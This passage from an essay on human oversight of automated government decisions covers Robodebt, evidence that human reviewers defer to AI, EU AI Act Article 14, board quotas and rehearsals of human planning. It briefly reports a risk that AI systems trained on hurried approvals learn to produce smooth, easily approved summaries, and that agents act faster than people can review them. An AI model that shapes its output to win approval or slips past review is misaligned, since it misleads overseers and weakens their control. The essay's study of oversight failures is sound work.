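Unlike the liver score, Robodebt's income averaging was a rule anyone could understand. Australia's benefits agency took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26. If she had reported earning less than that in a fortnight, the agency asked her to show that her report was correct, and demanded money back if she failed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes this process in detail, along with the decisions that led to it.

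The rule fails the tracking condition completely, because a person's entitlement depended on what she earned in the disputed fortnight, and the system entered the same average whatever she had earned. Officials had averaged incomes before, but relatively seldom and usually by agreement, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Automation turned this occasional shortcut into hundreds of thousands of demands and left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

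Many people were in a position to object, and several did. The Department of Social Services had advised that this use of averaging was unlawful, but the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. After heavy public criticism, the agency paused the scheme in January 2017. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it resumed. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued.

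It stopped only after Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, took test cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of the averaging process broke social security law, and two months later the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averages alone. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication.

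A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary on the website of the country's financial regulator, quotes the commissioner's dismay at "the ineffectiveness of what one might consider institutional checks and balances". In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, and concluded that it had too little admissible evidence to refer the two officials for prosecution. In June 2026 a judge approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government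 at more than $2.4 billion.

It took a Royal Commission, an anti-corruption inquiry with more than 40 witnesses, and almost eleven years from the Cabinet committee's approval to trace the Robodebt decisions to particular officials. During the scheme, the people who knew about the legal problem were mostly not the people who could stop it. Robodebt is therefore evidence against blaming every such failure on machines too complex to understand, because somebody always understood this system.

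Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed that anyone affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek a review, that departments should explain such systems in plain language, and that independent experts should be able to examine their rules. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance decisions, so that other people could learn of a successful appeal, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. These measures would have suited Robodebt well, because an expert could have found the error quickly. They would help less with the health ministry's plans, which even experts cannot explain.

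### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

A human reviewer helps only if she is free to question the rule behind a decision and able to see that it is wrong. An official who applied Robodebt's averaging rule by hand would have reached the same wrong figure. Spending an hour checking the demand sent to each of 400,000 people would have taken about 250 years of full-time work, or roughly 55 officials over the life of the scheme. At $100,000 a year each, they would have cost $25 million, about 1% of what the scheme eventually cost the government.

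In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice and override good advice. He thought the policies could even do harm, because a human signature makes a faulty system look safe and moves the blame from the agency that bought it to the clerk who uses it. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system, and to submit that evidence to public review.

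Green wrote before most people had used a chatbot, but newer evidence is consistent with Green's argument. In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for giving up control of one's own reasoning and adopting an AI's judgement. They gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and let them consult an assistant secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants did about 25 percentage points better when the assistant was right and about 15 points worse when it was wrong. Paying them for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

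These were volunteers solving short puzzles, and a caseworker with years of experience might be harder to mislead. But experience with a task doesn't guarantee attention. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car run straight into an object on the road. It also mentions Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone", for the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A ministry could create the appearance of tracing by having such a person sign its plans. If a plan went wrong, she would be blamed even though she was never in a position to know better.

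Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. These agents carry out many steps on their own and ask for permission along the way. Their plans and actions appear faster than the supervisor can read them, and after dozens of harmless requests she starts approving without looking. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

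Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make matters worse. Developers use people's approvals to train the next version of a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth summaries, which are easier to approve without thinking. This could happen without any developer intending it. They present the loop as a risk and don't measure it. Their paper argues a position from other people's studies, some of which are small or rely on users' self-reports.

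They consider the reply that people will adapt, as they learned to use search engines with some caution. They answer that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent acts and needs someone to authorise the action in time. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn. Airline pilots learned to supervise automation through training in how it fails and regular practice at flying by hand. That took decades and some disasters, in an industry that investigates every crash, whereas nobody investigates a badly planned maternity service in the same way.

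Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are cheap enough for a ministry to try next month. Reviewers can write down their own decision before they see the system's. Managers can plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. They can also check whether reviewers take longer over harder cases, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and have someone who gains nothing from a plan's approval decide whether to approve it. Mitchell and colleagues admit that timing reviews is a form of surveillance, that a reviewer who knows her manager is timing her can leave the file open for longer, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

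Planted errors seem the most useful of these measures because they produce a number that outsiders can understand. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, a claimant has some reason to trust them. If they catch 12, the department should stop claiming that a person checks each case. But planted errors test only for mistakes that someone has already thought of, so Robodebt's reviewers might have caught every mistyped income and still approved every debt calculated from averaged income.

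### What European law demands

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design systems that the act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets public benefits, a job or a loan. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, stop the system, and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. If a system recognises people's faces at a distance, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

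These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. As of December 2026, a European benefits office has about a year before Article 14 covers its software.

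The article's requirements are sound, and few laws mention people's tendency to trust machines. Its weakness is that it mostly concerns what people must be able to do. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind do little to address whether overseers can realistically exercise those abilities at every decision. A company could supply a clear manual, a warning against trusting the system too much and a stop button, and the reviewer could still approve everything.

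The act would also have missed both of the failures this section has described. It does not cover software that only carries out rules people wrote themselves, which probably describes Robodebt. It is also much stronger on allocation than on planning, because its list of high-risk uses is mainly about decisions on particular people. The list covers a system that decides whether a woman qualifies for treatment, but does not obviously cover one that recommends closing the ward where she would have been treated.

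### Quotas and rehearsals

Moon and Boudreaux, who developed the model of decisive coalitions, recommend in their RAND study that governments consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas such as elections, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The minimum would vary by area.

How many AI members a board can have depends on how a government words the rule. On the hospital board of five described earlier, any three members can settle a vote. If the rule is that machines must never be able to win by themselves, the board can have two AI members, since three could outvote the people. If every winning group of three must contain a majority of people, the board can have only one, because two AI members and one person could otherwise win together. The stricter rule seems better, since two AI members that voted alike would settle every vote on which the people disagreed.

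But the invented minister would satisfy any rule of this kind, because she is a human being and she alone approves the plan. A quota sets the number of people but does not ensure that they have grounds for their votes, so a government that adopted one might think it had secured human control when its members were only approving plans on cue. A quota would work better combined with planted errors, or with a rule that a human member must be able to propose a plan of her own.

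Boudreaux told RAND that he and his colleagues are also developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as developers already test whether a model could help with a cyberattack. These audits would be useful, but they would have to cover the ministry as well as the model, because a model that is harmless in one ministry may do a great deal of damage in another that has dismissed its planners.

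The more promising recommendation is that organisations test whether they could go back to human decisions. Hospitals regularly run their emergency generators to check that they work. The ministry could test its planners in the same way, by dividing the country into five regions and keeping ten people to plan a different region each year without the system. Every five years, each region would have a human plan to compare with the machine's. At £80,000 each, the ten planners would cost £800,000 a year, less than a hundredth of one per cent of a £20 billion health budget.

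Planners may not work hard on a plan they know nobody will use. A more serious rehearsal would put human plans into effect somewhere, but more people may die as a result. Suppose the machine's plans save 200 more lives a year across the country than human plans would. Using human plans for 1% of the population would then cause about two extra deaths a year. Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the system fails badly, and that 1,000 people would die before a ministry without practised planners could replace it. The expected loss is ten lives a year, so the rehearsal is justified if it prevents more than a fifth of those deaths. If the chance of failure is only 0.1%, the expected loss is one life a year, and the rehearsal would cause more deaths than it could prevent.

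Nobody knows the true figures, and the people living in the 1% might reasonably ask why they were chosen. Choosing the area by lot or asking for volunteers would be fairer. Some places might well volunteer, because they would get planners who could answer their letters.

Rehearsals also cannot make every decision reversible. Birk could keep excellent water engineers and still be unable to get its valley back. It would make sense to require much more human judgement before such a decision than before buying ambulances, which the ministry can resell.

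### What a public cannot hand over

Even if quotas and rehearsals worked, people would still have to decide which parts of government to keep for themselves. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argue that people cannot outsource setting the agenda, forming a common will, or making the final choice without undermining what makes these functions worthwhile.

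They think AI agents could help in politics by guiding people through complicated questions, warning them when someone is trying to manipulate them, and speaking up for them against companies and governments. They worry more about who controls the agents. A president with a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy could wear the state "like an exoskeleton", with no officials in a position to refuse orders.

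They want to keep the three functions human because of what each does for people. If a neglected community sends an AI representative to a meeting, the others will learn its views, but they will not have met anyone from it or had to treat anyone from it as an equal. People also change their minds when they argue with each other, so software that finds the midpoint of their existing opinions skips the discussion that might have improved them. People who lose the final vote have more reason to accept the result if they can see how it was reached. Anyone can understand a count of hands, and a loser who suspects cheating can ask for a recount.

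The argument about the final choice is the strongest because it gives even someone who dislikes politics a reason to want people to keep that choice. The argument about meetings will not persuade someone in Birk who only wants clean water and would rather spend the evening at home. She might add that parties, civil servants and newspapers have always set the agenda with little input from her. That is true, but she could join a party, stand against one or start a newsletter, and people like her have occasionally put a question on the agenda that nobody in power wanted there.

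Help is also hard to distinguish from outsourcing. Suppose the midwife who knows about the flooded road asks an AI system to draft a proposal to keep the ward open from November to March. The system works out the cost and helps her find 500 people to sign the proposal. If the board then has to vote on it, she has set part of the agenda, no matter how much of it the machine wrote. If the proposal instead goes to the planning system, which ranks it 41st and sends the board only the top three, she has only supplied the system with data.
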